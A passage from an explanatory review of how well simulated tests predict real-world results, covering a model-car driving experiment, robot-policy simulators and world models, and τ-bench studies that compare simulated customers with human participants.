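where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how fast a point moves along each path without turning back. A common picture is a person on one path and a dog on the other, and the distance is the shortest leash that lets both walk to the end. For the end-to-end program in the hard scenario, it was 3.25 m in software-in-the-loop testing, 3.55 m with the real vehicle and 0.30 m in mixed reality. For the modular program, the figures were 1.37, 1.49 and 0.84 m.

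These comparisons come close to changing one part at a time. Moving from software- to vehicle-in-the-loop testing makes the car's motion real, which barely helped. The end-to-end program still failed all its hard runs, and the distance from the real path grew slightly in three of the four comparisons. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing did reproduce two failures of the modular program, but one was at a different obstacle and the other was in a different part of the track. Moving from there to mixed reality makes everything in the sensor data real except the obstacles. This corrected the verdicts, and the modular program collided in the same place as in reality.

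To check why the modular program failed, the researchers also ran it without its perception, giving the planner the obstacles' exact positions. The real car then completed all eight hard runs, up from four with its own sensor. The simulated car also completed all eight, and its distance from the real car's path fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m. So the planner and controller could handle the track, and the simulator had missed the failures because its depth sensor was too good.

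### Was the car's motion really less important?

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude from these results that the perception gap contributes more to differences in behaviour than the actuation gap, which is the difference between how the simulated and physical cars respond to commands. But the simulated car's motion was also far from accurate. When both cars received the same throttle commands for three seconds, the real one travelled 2.87 m on average and the simulated one travelled 0.87 m farther. (The paper also gives the simulated car a much lower average speed, which is hard to reconcile with the longer distance.) The simulated car had a turning radius of 0.98 m in both directions, while the real one needed 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left, an asymmetry that the simulation did not model.

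Such errors may have done little harm because the program keeps correcting them. If the car turns too sharply, the next sensor reading shows that it is off course, and the controller steers it back. The program can't correct errors about where the obstacles are in this way. This would explain why the simulated and real paths agreed well once the modular program knew the exact obstacle positions.

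Vehicle-in-the-loop testing also had a turning-radius error of zero, but that is almost inevitable because the test moves a real car. Similarly, mixed-reality images scored 0.93 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical to the real image, while purely simulated images scored 0.21, but most of each mixed-reality image is the real camera image. The comparisons of driving behaviour are better evidence than these two measures, because using a real car or a real image doesn't guarantee that a test reaches the right verdict.

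The ranking of perception over motion may not generalise, because the experiment never combined real sensor data with simulated motion. That combination is hard to arrange, since something has to physically move the camera. The researchers therefore measured the effect of real motion only with simulated images. As in the refund example with real users and real tools, a component can matter little while another is simulated and much more once both are real. The runs with exact obstacle positions partly address this concern, but only for the modular program and one track.

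The car was also small and averaged only 0.61 m/s in the throttle tests, too slow to test the skidding or weight shifts that a full-size car can undergo under hard braking. The simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which was a particular handicap for a network trained only on real ones. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up may have exaggerated the gap, especially for programs that depend heavily on perception. A full-size car with a better simulator could therefore have a smaller perception gap and a larger actuation gap.

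Some of these comparisons rest on too few runs to be strong evidence. If the modular program were equally likely to fail in reality and in simulation, a split at least as uneven as four failures to none, with eight runs each, would still occur about 8% of the time. The split of four to two between real and vehicle-in-the-loop runs is almost no evidence of a difference. Even the exact match between real and mixed-reality runs is weak evidence of equal failure rates, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The match in collision locations is more convincing. The end-to-end program's five failures in simulation and none in reality are very unlikely to be chance, but they come from one network on one track.

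The paper also doesn't report how far apart two real runs of the same program lie, so it is unclear whether the path distance of 0.30 m in mixed reality is an error or ordinary variation. Mixed reality also depends on drawing the virtual obstacle in the right place. The drawn and real outlines overlapped by 90% with one obstacle 120 cm away, but by only 29% with two obstacles at 160 cm. A faster car, which has to react to distant objects, would need better alignment.

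### Timing and the control computer

In all four kinds of test, including the "real" one, the driving program ran on the same desktop workstation. The car sent its images over a local wireless network and received commands back. Each calculation took about 15 milliseconds for the end-to-end program and 20 for the modular one, and the car received a new command about every 50 milliseconds. The researchers used the same computer throughout so that differences in delay wouldn't distort the comparison. This makes the effects of images and motion easier to separate, but the experiment didn't test what happens when the program runs on the computer inside a car.

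Delay matters more at higher speeds. With an extra 50 milliseconds of delay, a car travels another 3 centimetres before reacting at 0.61 m/s, but another 1.7 metres at 120 km/h, which can decide whether it stops in time. The small car would therefore have been poorly suited to finding timing failures even if the researchers had changed the computer.

Hardware-in-the-loop studies should provide this missing evidence, but there are few of them. Among the 179 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 survey that try to reduce the reality gap, six put a controller or electronic control unit into a simulated loop. Two others simulate the timing of the computing hardware, one by calibrating delays against measurements from a real processor and the other by injecting delays into the test. Across all 235 studies in the survey, only six report delay or running time as a measure. The survey counts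 studies and does not pool their results, so it does not estimate how often a control unit's timing changes a verdict.

Comparisons between vehicle-in-the-loop platforms and road tests don't show whether the control unit must be real. Cheng and colleagues cite AD-VILS, a platform that connects a real car to a simulator. Its developers compared its results with those of real driving, but both the platform and the road test use a real control unit. Agreement between them can support the simulated traffic and sensor data, but it cannot show what would go wrong if a desktop computer replaced the control unit. Testing that would require driving the same car around the same track twice, once with the program running on a desktop computer and once with it running on the car's control unit.

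### Checking whether the simulation stayed valid

A team with thousands of test cases cannot run them all in a real car. Steimle and colleagues cite a calculation in which one set of driving scenarios still produced 120 million test cases after a large reduction. They propose a method for assigning each case the cheapest set-up that is good enough, and for detecting afterwards if that set-up was inadequate.

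The method relies on a validity range for every part of the set-up. In an example with illustrative numbers, a simple model of the car's motion is valid for sideways accelerations of up to 3 m/s², and a more detailed one for up to 8 m/s². The tester first finds the benches that can run the system under test, which rules out a purely simulated bench if the test concerns a physical control unit. For each remaining bench, the tester combines the parts whose range covers what is likely to happen in the test into complete set-ups. The tester also has to check each combination, because connecting the parts can introduce delays or numerical errors.

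The next step is to compare costs. If $K_{e,c}$ is the cost of part $e$ by criterion $c$, such as time or money, and $a_c$ is the weight of that criterion, a set-up costs

$$K = \sum_{e} \sum_{c} a_c \, K_{e,c}, \qquad \sum_c a_c = 1.$$

The tester rules out any set-up with a model that doesn't fit the test, however low its cost, and runs the case on the lowest-cost set-up that remains.

After the run, the tester checks whether every part stayed within its range. Suppose a car on a motorway brakes in front of the test car. The tester expects the driving program to brake too and chooses the simple motion model. Instead, the program swerves into the next lane, and the sideways acceleration exceeds 3 m/s². The result doesn't count, whether or not the car crashed. The tester adds the swerve to the expected course of the test, chooses a set-up that can handle it and repeats the run.

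The repeat doesn't have to be more real. Here, using the detailed motion model with the same bench and control unit may be enough. The case moves to a physical car only if no cheaper set-up covers the swerve. If no available set-up covers it, the method stops without a result.

This idea would also work for a mocked refund tool. If the agent tries to refund one bottle from an order of three and the mock's author never considered partial refunds, the run should count as invalid, not as a failure. The mock could record every call it wasn't written to handle, and a tester could repeat those runs in a sandbox.

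The ranges are hard to establish. When Steimle and colleagues wrote, there were accepted measures of validity for some models of vehicle motion but not for most sensor models, so experts had to judge the sensor models by eye. Applied strictly, the method would reject any model without an objectively established range. In the model-car experiment, the simulated sensor data caused most of the wrong verdicts, so the missing ranges were the ones a tester would have needed most. Checking only the motion model's outputs would not have caught the overly clean depth readings.

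### Which parts researchers have studied

The 2026 survey shows where the research effort has gone. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the 235 studies by the part of the reality gap that each one addresses:

| Part of the gap | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 84 | 35.7% |
| Driving scenario | 51 | 21.7% |
| The system as a whole | 22 | 9.4% |
| Actuation | 21 | 8.9% |
| Behaviour | 15 | 6.4% |
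| Localisation (the car's estimate of its own position) | 0 | 0% |
| Several parts equally | 42 | 17.9% |

Seven studies work on position estimates in some form, but none sets out to measure or reduce the part of the gap that comes from localisation. The model-car experiment didn't measure it either, because the modular program received the car's position from the motion-capture system even in the real runs. No car on a public road has a position estimate accurate to a millimetre.

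The table counts publications, so it does not rank the parts by risk. Some parts are easier to publish on than others. Of the 91 studies that report no physical equipment, 30 deal with camera perception, which researchers can study with public image collections and no car. A zero for localisation means that no study in this sample examined that part of the gap, so its effect is unknown.

A little over half of the studies (132) make a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. But a matched comparison may use only recorded images. If the program steers left, the next recorded image still shows the view from the original path. A test can show whether an error grows or the program corrects it only if each action affects the next observation.

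A study normally has to measure more than one thing to trace a difference from the sensor to the final verdict. The survey distinguishes four families of measures: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use at least two of these, nine use at least three, and three use all four. These studies may still report the measures side by side without testing whether one difference caused another, and the survey did not record how many established the causal chain.

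Ranking the parts by risk would require knowing, for each part, how often it differs from reality in the situations that matter, how often that difference changes the verdict, and how serious the wrong verdict is. The model-car experiment shows only how often the difference changes the verdict, and only for two parts, two programs and three scenarios.

### When assessors accept a simulated result

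Bodies that assess cars have to decide when a simulated result counts, usually before the car's staged release on public roads. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, has published guidelines on assessing automated driving. According to the survey, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulation for scenarios outside that comparison. For example, a simulator that matched reality on dry roads would need further justification before its results on wet roads counted.

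Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a virtual testing protocol that requires the simulation model to qualify first and physical tests to verify the results afterwards. Within the specified procedure, the protocol permits idealised perception, so the simulation may give the driving system the exact positions of other objects instead of requiring it to detect them with its sensors.

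That is reasonable if the question is whether the car brakes and steers correctly once it has detected a hazard. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that a model qualified this way supports only a limited assessment and does not establish that perception is robust. In the model-car experiment, for example, the modular program completed all eight hard runs in both simulation and reality when it was given exact obstacle positions, so a comparison of the two would have found perfect agreement. With its own sensor, the real car failed half of those runs. Physical verification would catch this only if the car had to use its own sensors and the tests included an obstacle that comes into view late, such as one just after a bend.

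## Robot policies tried both in simulation and in the real world

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, and often a written instruction such as "pick up the can", into movements of a robot arm. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which combine image recognition, language and movement in one neural network. Testing a policy on a physical robot is slow because someone has to watch for danger and reset the objects after each attempt.

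Robot researchers often test policies in simulators, and some check the simulator with paired trials, in which the same policy attempts the same task from matching starting positions in the simulator and on the real robot. Repeating this with several policies gives a list of simulated scores and a list of real ones. Researchers usually compare the lists with the Pearson correlation *r* and with mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalises a simulator for misranking policies whose real scores differ widely.

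The images, the arm's motion and the contact with objects all differ between the simulated and real runs of a paired trial. To find which one caused a difference in results, researchers have to vary the simulator one part at a time.

### SIMPLER: matching the images and the controller

In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues tested robot policies both in the real world and in SIMPLER, a set of simulators that later teams still use for comparison. SIMPLER copies two real set-ups. In one, a Google robot picks up a can, moves objects next to each other and opens drawers. In the other, a smaller arm called the WidowX stacks blocks and puts food on plates or in baskets. The team tested six policies on the Google robot and three on the WidowX, with about 1,500 real attempts in total. The operators stopped the weakest policy after two attempts at the drawers because it might have damaged the robot.

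A policy only requests a movement. A controller then drives the joints, and the result depends on each joint's stiffness and damping. To match this behaviour, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the real one's path:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert x_i - x_i' \rVert + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \arcsin\!\left(\frac{\lVert R_i - R_i' \rVert_F}{2\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

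Here $x_i$ and $R_i$ are the real gripper's position and orientation at step $i$, and $x_i'$ and $R_i'$ are the simulated ones. The researchers searched for the stiffness and damping that minimized $L$. When they just copied the real controller's settings, the simulated gripper missed the can while replaying a successful grasp.

A poorer match made the ranking worse. On the can task, the best settings had an error $L$ of 0.131 and an MMRV of 0.031. Settings with errors of 0.267 and 0.432 had MMRVs of 0.070 and 0.100.

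To match the simulated images to real ones, the researchers put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated robot and objects, projected real textures onto the objects, and adjusted the robot's colours. They then repeated the drawer tasks with three policies, without some of these steps. The gap in this table is the average absolute difference between simulated and real success rates.

| Real background | Matched drawer | Matched robot | Gap (points) | MMRV |
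|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 27.2 | 0.087 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 32.8 | 0.087 |
| Yes | No | No | 19.8 | 0.087 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 25.3 | 0.142 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 13.6 | 0.050 |

All three steps together halved the gap, but matching only the drawer and the robot gave a larger gap than matching nothing. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between the parts of a scene disturb the policies. The MMRV values are weaker evidence because three policies form few pairs that could be misranked. The rise to 0.142, for example, comes entirely from two policies that tied in the simulator.

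The study also tried varying the room, lighting and table surface at random and averaging the scores. Across the can, object-moving and drawer tasks, this gave an average *r* of 0.778 and an MMRV of 0.143, compared with 0.924 and 0.056 for matched images.

Visual errors in a simulator distort a ranking of policies because they affect some policies more than others. The most sensitive were Octo-Base, an open policy, and a version of Google's RT-1 saved after 15% of its training. This early RT-1 picked up the can in 92% of real attempts but 71% of simulated ones, while the fully trained version succeeded in 85% of real attempts and 86% of simulated ones. Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but it succeeded in 29% of attempts with one of the versions coloured to match the real arm.

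The researchers then covered the real robot's arm in gift wrap to check whether Octo-Base depended on the arm's appearance. Its success rate fell from 29% to zero. RT-1-X, a policy that was less affected by colour changes in the simulator, fell from 76% to 52%. The simulator had correctly predicted that Octo-Base was more fragile, at least in relative terms, though the two losses were similar in percentage points.

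### What improved the correlation for newer policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulated benchmarks, using five newer VLAs from the π and GR00T families and nine table-top tasks. The researchers disturbed the tasks by changing the image (with blur or different lighting, for example), the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled. Each policy made five real and 20 simulated attempts per task and disturbance, for a total of 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated.

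| Benchmark | Average *r* | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies | 0.878 | 0.015 |

The choice of simulator mattered much more than the exact object for predicting real rankings. REALM replaced a banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, and the success rates changed but the five policies stayed in the same order. REALM concludes that a simulator's fidelity mostly determines how well it predicts real rankings. However, the object test covered only one task, and the three benchmarks differ in physics engine, graphics and much else, so comparing them cannot show which kind of fidelity mattered.

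The researchers also asked whether policies failed for the same reasons in both places. For a policy with success rate $S_d$ under disturbance $d$, they defined its sensitivity as

$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are its success rates under the least and most harmful disturbances. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, with an average sensitivity of 1.00. Layout followed at 0.68, wording at 0.24 and image changes at 0.01. REALM came close to this pattern. VLA-Arena made layout the worst problem and gave unfamiliar objects only 0.30, while SIMPLER, which had no test with unfamiliar objects, gave image changes 0.54. A team using SIMPLER to decide what to fix could have spent its time on lighting problems that hardly mattered on the real robot.

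The third ingredient was fine-tuning, which here meant brief extra training on demonstrations recorded in the simulator. A policy trained on other images may do badly in a simulator only because everything looks unfamiliar, and a little fine-tuning can correct this. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with the real robot. With 20, the pattern of failures matched the real robot's less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

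However, fine-tuning changes the policy under test, so the simulated score no longer describes the original policy. The researchers also found the best number of demonstrations, ten, by comparing the results with real scores, so only a trial with other policies could show whether ten is a good number in general.

SIMPLER's average correlation with real-world scores (*r*) was 0.924 in the original study and 0.402 in this one. The drop can't be attributed to the new policies alone, because the robot arm, tasks and disturbances also changed. The real-world scores were also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, because each came from at most 45 attempts per policy and disturbance. Still, the drop shows that a high correlation measured with one robot and one set of policies does not establish that a simulator is accurate in general.

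A benchmark with a low correlation can still identify the best policy. SIMPLER did so for two of the three disturbances it covered, and it was the only benchmark to do so for image changes.

### Video models as test environments

The simulators described so far calculate movement with a physics engine. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings of real robots to generate the next camera image from the previous images and the robot's action. The policy acts on the generated image, the network generates another, and the cycle repeats. A world model is the robot counterpart of an emulated tool. If it generates a faulty image, that image becomes part of the input for the next one.

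*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies in such a model. The tests started from the first camera images of real episodes in RoboArena, a project in which people at different sites run policies on their own robots and grade the results. The model produced 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each, using about 100 hours of computing time on H100 chips. The paper compared the results with RoboArena's existing leaderboard, without running new real trials, and found a correlation (*r*) of 0.989.

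That figure depends on the scorer as well as the world model. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The grading rules gave partial credit when the video itself went wrong, so a policy whose target object vanished at the moment of contact could still get 3 points. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, *r* fell to 0.944. When only complete successes counted, *r* was 0.901 with GPT-4o and 0.876 with Gemini. The rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.862 when the judge used the wrist camera to decide whether the robot had succeeded, because that view contained more faulty images.

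Partial credit makes sense for ranking policies because it avoids penalizing them for the model's mistakes. But a developer can't tell from an average grade out of 5 how often the robot will finish the job.

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) compared robot policies' scores in a world model and on a real robot, using the same scale for both. They tested four types of policy, each saved at several stages of training, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. For each task, every saved version started from the same 20 positions in both settings.

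The scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but on every task except block-pushing they tended to be slightly higher in the world model. The researchers note that developers can still use the world model to select promising policies, but a policy that only just reaches a required success rate there may miss it in reality. The test conditions were also favourable, because the starting positions came from the same distribution as the world model's training data.

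### Simulators built from a single video

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, used a physics engine but automated the construction of simulated scenes. Their software finds the objects in a video of a real scene, generates a 3D model of each and uses a vision-language model to estimate physical properties such as mass and friction. They ran paired simulated and real trials on seven tasks. Five general-purpose policies attempted the four easier tasks, and three policies with extra training on 50 real demonstrations per task attempted the three harder ones. The mean *r* was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018.

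PolaRiS, another system that reconstructs real scenes, had a mean correlation more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's on the same policies. But PolaRiS gets better results when users first fine-tune the policies briefly on its simulated data, and the comparison left out this step. The comparison therefore shows that SimFoundry does better than PolaRiS without this fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that SimFoundry would do better if users ran each system as recommended.

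SimFoundry can also generate training data, and a separate experiment suggests that training a policy in a simulator can make the simulator a less accurate test of that policy. Ranawaka and colleagues ran three versions of the policy π0.5 on 13 tasks. The version without SimFoundry training succeeded in 30% of simulated attempts and 28% of real ones. The other two, trained on SimFoundry data, succeeded in 51% and 61% of simulated attempts but 45% and 46% of real ones. The simulator therefore showed a 10-point gap between these two versions, when the real gap was 1 point.

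### How much a high correlation proves

With few policies, a high correlation can arise by chance. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, *r* would still exceed 0.9 about 14% of the time with three policies, 2% with five and 0.1% with eight. A single *r* of 0.911 from five policies is compatible with a true value from about 0.15 to 0.99. SimFoundry's average over seven tasks is more reliable than a single correlation, but the tasks aren't seven independent tests because the same policies recur across them. RoboWorld's 0.989 from eight policies is much stronger evidence, compatible with a true value from about 0.94 to nearly 1.

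SIMPLER's block-stacking task shows that a perfect correlation between simulated and real success rates can mean little. Two of the three policies never succeeded in either environment. The third succeeded in three of 24 real attempts (12.5%) and in 4.2% of simulated ones. The correlation was 1.000, but any success rates above zero for the third policy would have given the same result.

Widely spaced policies also raise the correlation. Here are SIMPLER's results for picking up the can, which had an *r* of 0.976:

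| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The simulator ranked the three best policies in reverse order. Without the two weakest policies, *r* falls to 0.62. On the drawer tasks, where the remaining four differ more in the real world, *r* falls only from 0.915 to 0.89. The reversal may be partly chance, since the best and third-best policies succeeded 69 and 64 times in 75 real attempts. But a developer seldom needs a simulator to tell a finished policy from one that has barely started training. Developers comparing several promising versions of one policy need the simulator to be accurate for policies that perform similarly, which a correlation across policies of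 widely different quality does not measure.

This agreement may not extend to new policies. Li, Hsu and colleagues later added a seventh policy, trained only on picking up cans. The correlation hardly changed, at 0.959, and MMRV stayed low. But the new policy succeeded in 68% of real attempts and 40% of simulated ones, a larger gap than for any of the other six. The simulator ranked it fairly well but gave a badly misleading estimate of its success rate. A fair test of a simulator should include policies that played no part in building or tuning it, preferably of a different type.

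In RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to turn ordinary scenes into eight unusual settings, including spacecraft interiors, mine tunnels and operating theatres. Scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard from the ordinary scenes. RoboWorld takes this as a sign that the method could test robots where real trials are impractical, but the study did not test a robot in a real mine for comparison. The correlation may be high only because generally capable policies do better everywhere, in which case it would be weak evidence that the simulator reproduces a particular place.

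### Appearance, control, contact and variety of scenes

The evidence is strongest for *appearance*. Matching the images halved SIMPLER's gap, much as real camera images corrected the verdicts in the model-car experiment. Simulated images could still distort results for the newer VLAs, even though blur and changed lighting hardly affected them on the real robot. A simulated scene differs from a real one in many more ways, and the same policies were far more sensitive to image changes in SIMPLER than in reality.

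For *control*, SIMPLER's MMRV tripled when the simulated arm followed commands less accurately. RoboWorld ranked its policies well with a much cruder method, which calculates the arm's position by adding up the policy's commands, as if the arm always moved exactly as commanded. This may be good enough for picking up a light object, but a real arm pulling at a jammed drawer stops while the calculated position keeps moving.

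*Contact physics* seemed to matter little in SIMPLER. The researchers varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction eightfold. Success rates moved by up to 15%, but MMRV stayed at 0.031. However, they mostly used rigid objects, whose behaviour physics engines reproduce fairly well. Jeon and colleagues name sustained contact as a main weakness of video models, which struggle to keep an object consistent while a robot handles it. Wang, Syed and colleagues included ropes and piles but did not vary the contact behaviour on its own, so it is unknown how much it contributed to the slightly inflated scores.

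Copying one scene more accurately cannot make up for a lack of variety. RoboWorld's correlation rose as the researchers added trials that covered more tasks and places. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned videos from several robot datasets into about 100 simulated scenes and tested six VLAs. Success fell in scenes unlike the policies' training data and when the researchers changed the background, colours or object positions, but the ranking of the policies stayed fairly consistent. A test on one familiar table might therefore identify the better policy but overstate how well it will work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

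## Experiments that replace the simulated user and the automatic score with people

A customer-service agent receives only text from its customer, so researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and leave the rest of the test unchanged. Two groups did this in 2026 with τ-bench, the benchmark the water-bottle refund comes from.

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer from a written instruction, and the agent scores 1 or 0 depending on the final database and the information in its messages. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, she wants to exchange only the thermostat.

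This scoring works only if the customer follows the instruction. If she forgets to mention the thermostat, the agent scores 0 even when it does everything she asks.

### The same 165 tasks with people and with 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website for research participants. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, for 495 conversations in total. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

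The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people, by τ-bench's own scoring. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, and the highest rate was 77.8%. That 14-point difference is the largest among many simulators, so a typical one overstated success by less.

The simulated customers differed from people in four ways, one of which was communication style. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. People used polite phrases in 15.3% of their turns, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o.

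People also gave *information* more gradually. In one task, the agent asked a customer returning an air purifier for a name, postcode and order number. One participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wrote "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight.

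On *clarification*, simulated users differed from people in both directions. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%, even when its instruction was clear. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, did so in 3.0% of its turns and used phrases such as "definitely" about ten times as often as people.

The last difference was in *reactions to errors*. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, whereas GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking and moved on to adding three bags. GPT-4o proposed a change of plan in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. But the researchers counted such phrases in all turns, not only those that followed a mistake by the agent, so the percentages don't measure how customers respond to a particular error.

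Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible because an agent that receives the order details at once has fewer chances to go wrong. But they didn't vary the four behaviours separately, so they couldn't determine which of them raised the success rate.

### What the User-Sim Index measures

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index (USI) from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, such as the share of polite turns, they compared the simulator's average $M$ with the human average $H$:

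$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o's politeness score is 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. Averaging such scores gives one number for each of the four kinds of behaviour, $D_1$ to $D_4$.

The index also includes the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares the agent's success with simulated and human customers. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated

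$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $S_b$ is the set of tasks at level $b$, $N$ is the number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ are the agent's success rates at that level. Both simulators and people also rated the conversations in a survey, and $E$ is 100 minus the average difference between their ratings as a percentage of the scale. The index is the average of the six parts:

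$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + E\bigr).$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the three groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling for a simulator. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5.

| Customer | USI | ECE (percentage points) |
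|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| CoSER-8B (specialised) | 67.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.1 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |
| HumanLike-7B (specialised) | 59.8 | 22.0 |

A simulator with a higher USI does not necessarily predict success rates more accurately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest USI scores, but its success rates were as close to the human ones as two groups of people's were to each other. GPT-5.1 behaved more like a person but predicted success much less accurately. The ECE is therefore the more useful measure for a shop that only wants to know how often its agent will succeed, while a team studying how the agent copes with terse or annoyed customers needs the behavioural scores. A simulator's low ECE with one agent may be partly luck, because errors in different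 behaviours can cancel out.

Four of the 31 simulators were models specially trained to imitate users or to sound more human. With all four, the agent's success rate was below the 63.6% it achieved with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complex instructions, which would make the low rates a flaw in the simulators rather than a sign of realistically difficult customers. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. An agent cannot make the expected change to an order if the customer never asks for it. The researchers also cite the models' low USI scores, but this is weak evidence in the case of CoSER-8B, which scored higher than several Claude and Gemini models.

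### Prompting moved some behaviours and worsened the total

One possible remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a new prompt that told the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. The share of the model's words that came in the first two turns also moved towards the human figure. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and expressions of emotion became rarer when they needed to become more common. Overall, the USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work, but someone would need to check it against people before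 relying on it.

### Errors that depend on the task and on the customer

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks in τ-bench. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and in 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may communicate more clearly as the customer, or it may have seen τ-bench during training. The study can't separate these explanations.

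For the comparison with people, the researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks into six levels by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each level. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each participant attempted four tasks.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, compared with 50.0% in the simulated runs on the same 18 tasks. The difference was larger on some groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and with 39.0% of people on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

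The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to how they were chosen. A measured success rate of zero can only err by being too low. A task with a true rate of 30.8% would still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so choosing tasks that scored zero selects some that were merely unlucky. The drop at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, because the simulator's average over all retail tasks was 68% and chance alone would tend to raise a second measurement. But that drop was measured on only three tasks. Zhou and colleagues reduced the selection problem by defining difficulty as the average success across all their simulators.

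The size of the error also depended on who the customer was. Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who mostly used Standard American English (SAE) with Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers, and the ECE was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, although only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. The dialect difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

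Prompting had mixed results here too. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the ECE for AAVE speakers and for participants in India and Kenya, but raised it for speakers of Standard American English and participants in Nigeria. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the ECE by 7.9 points for India and raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

### Where the two studies differ

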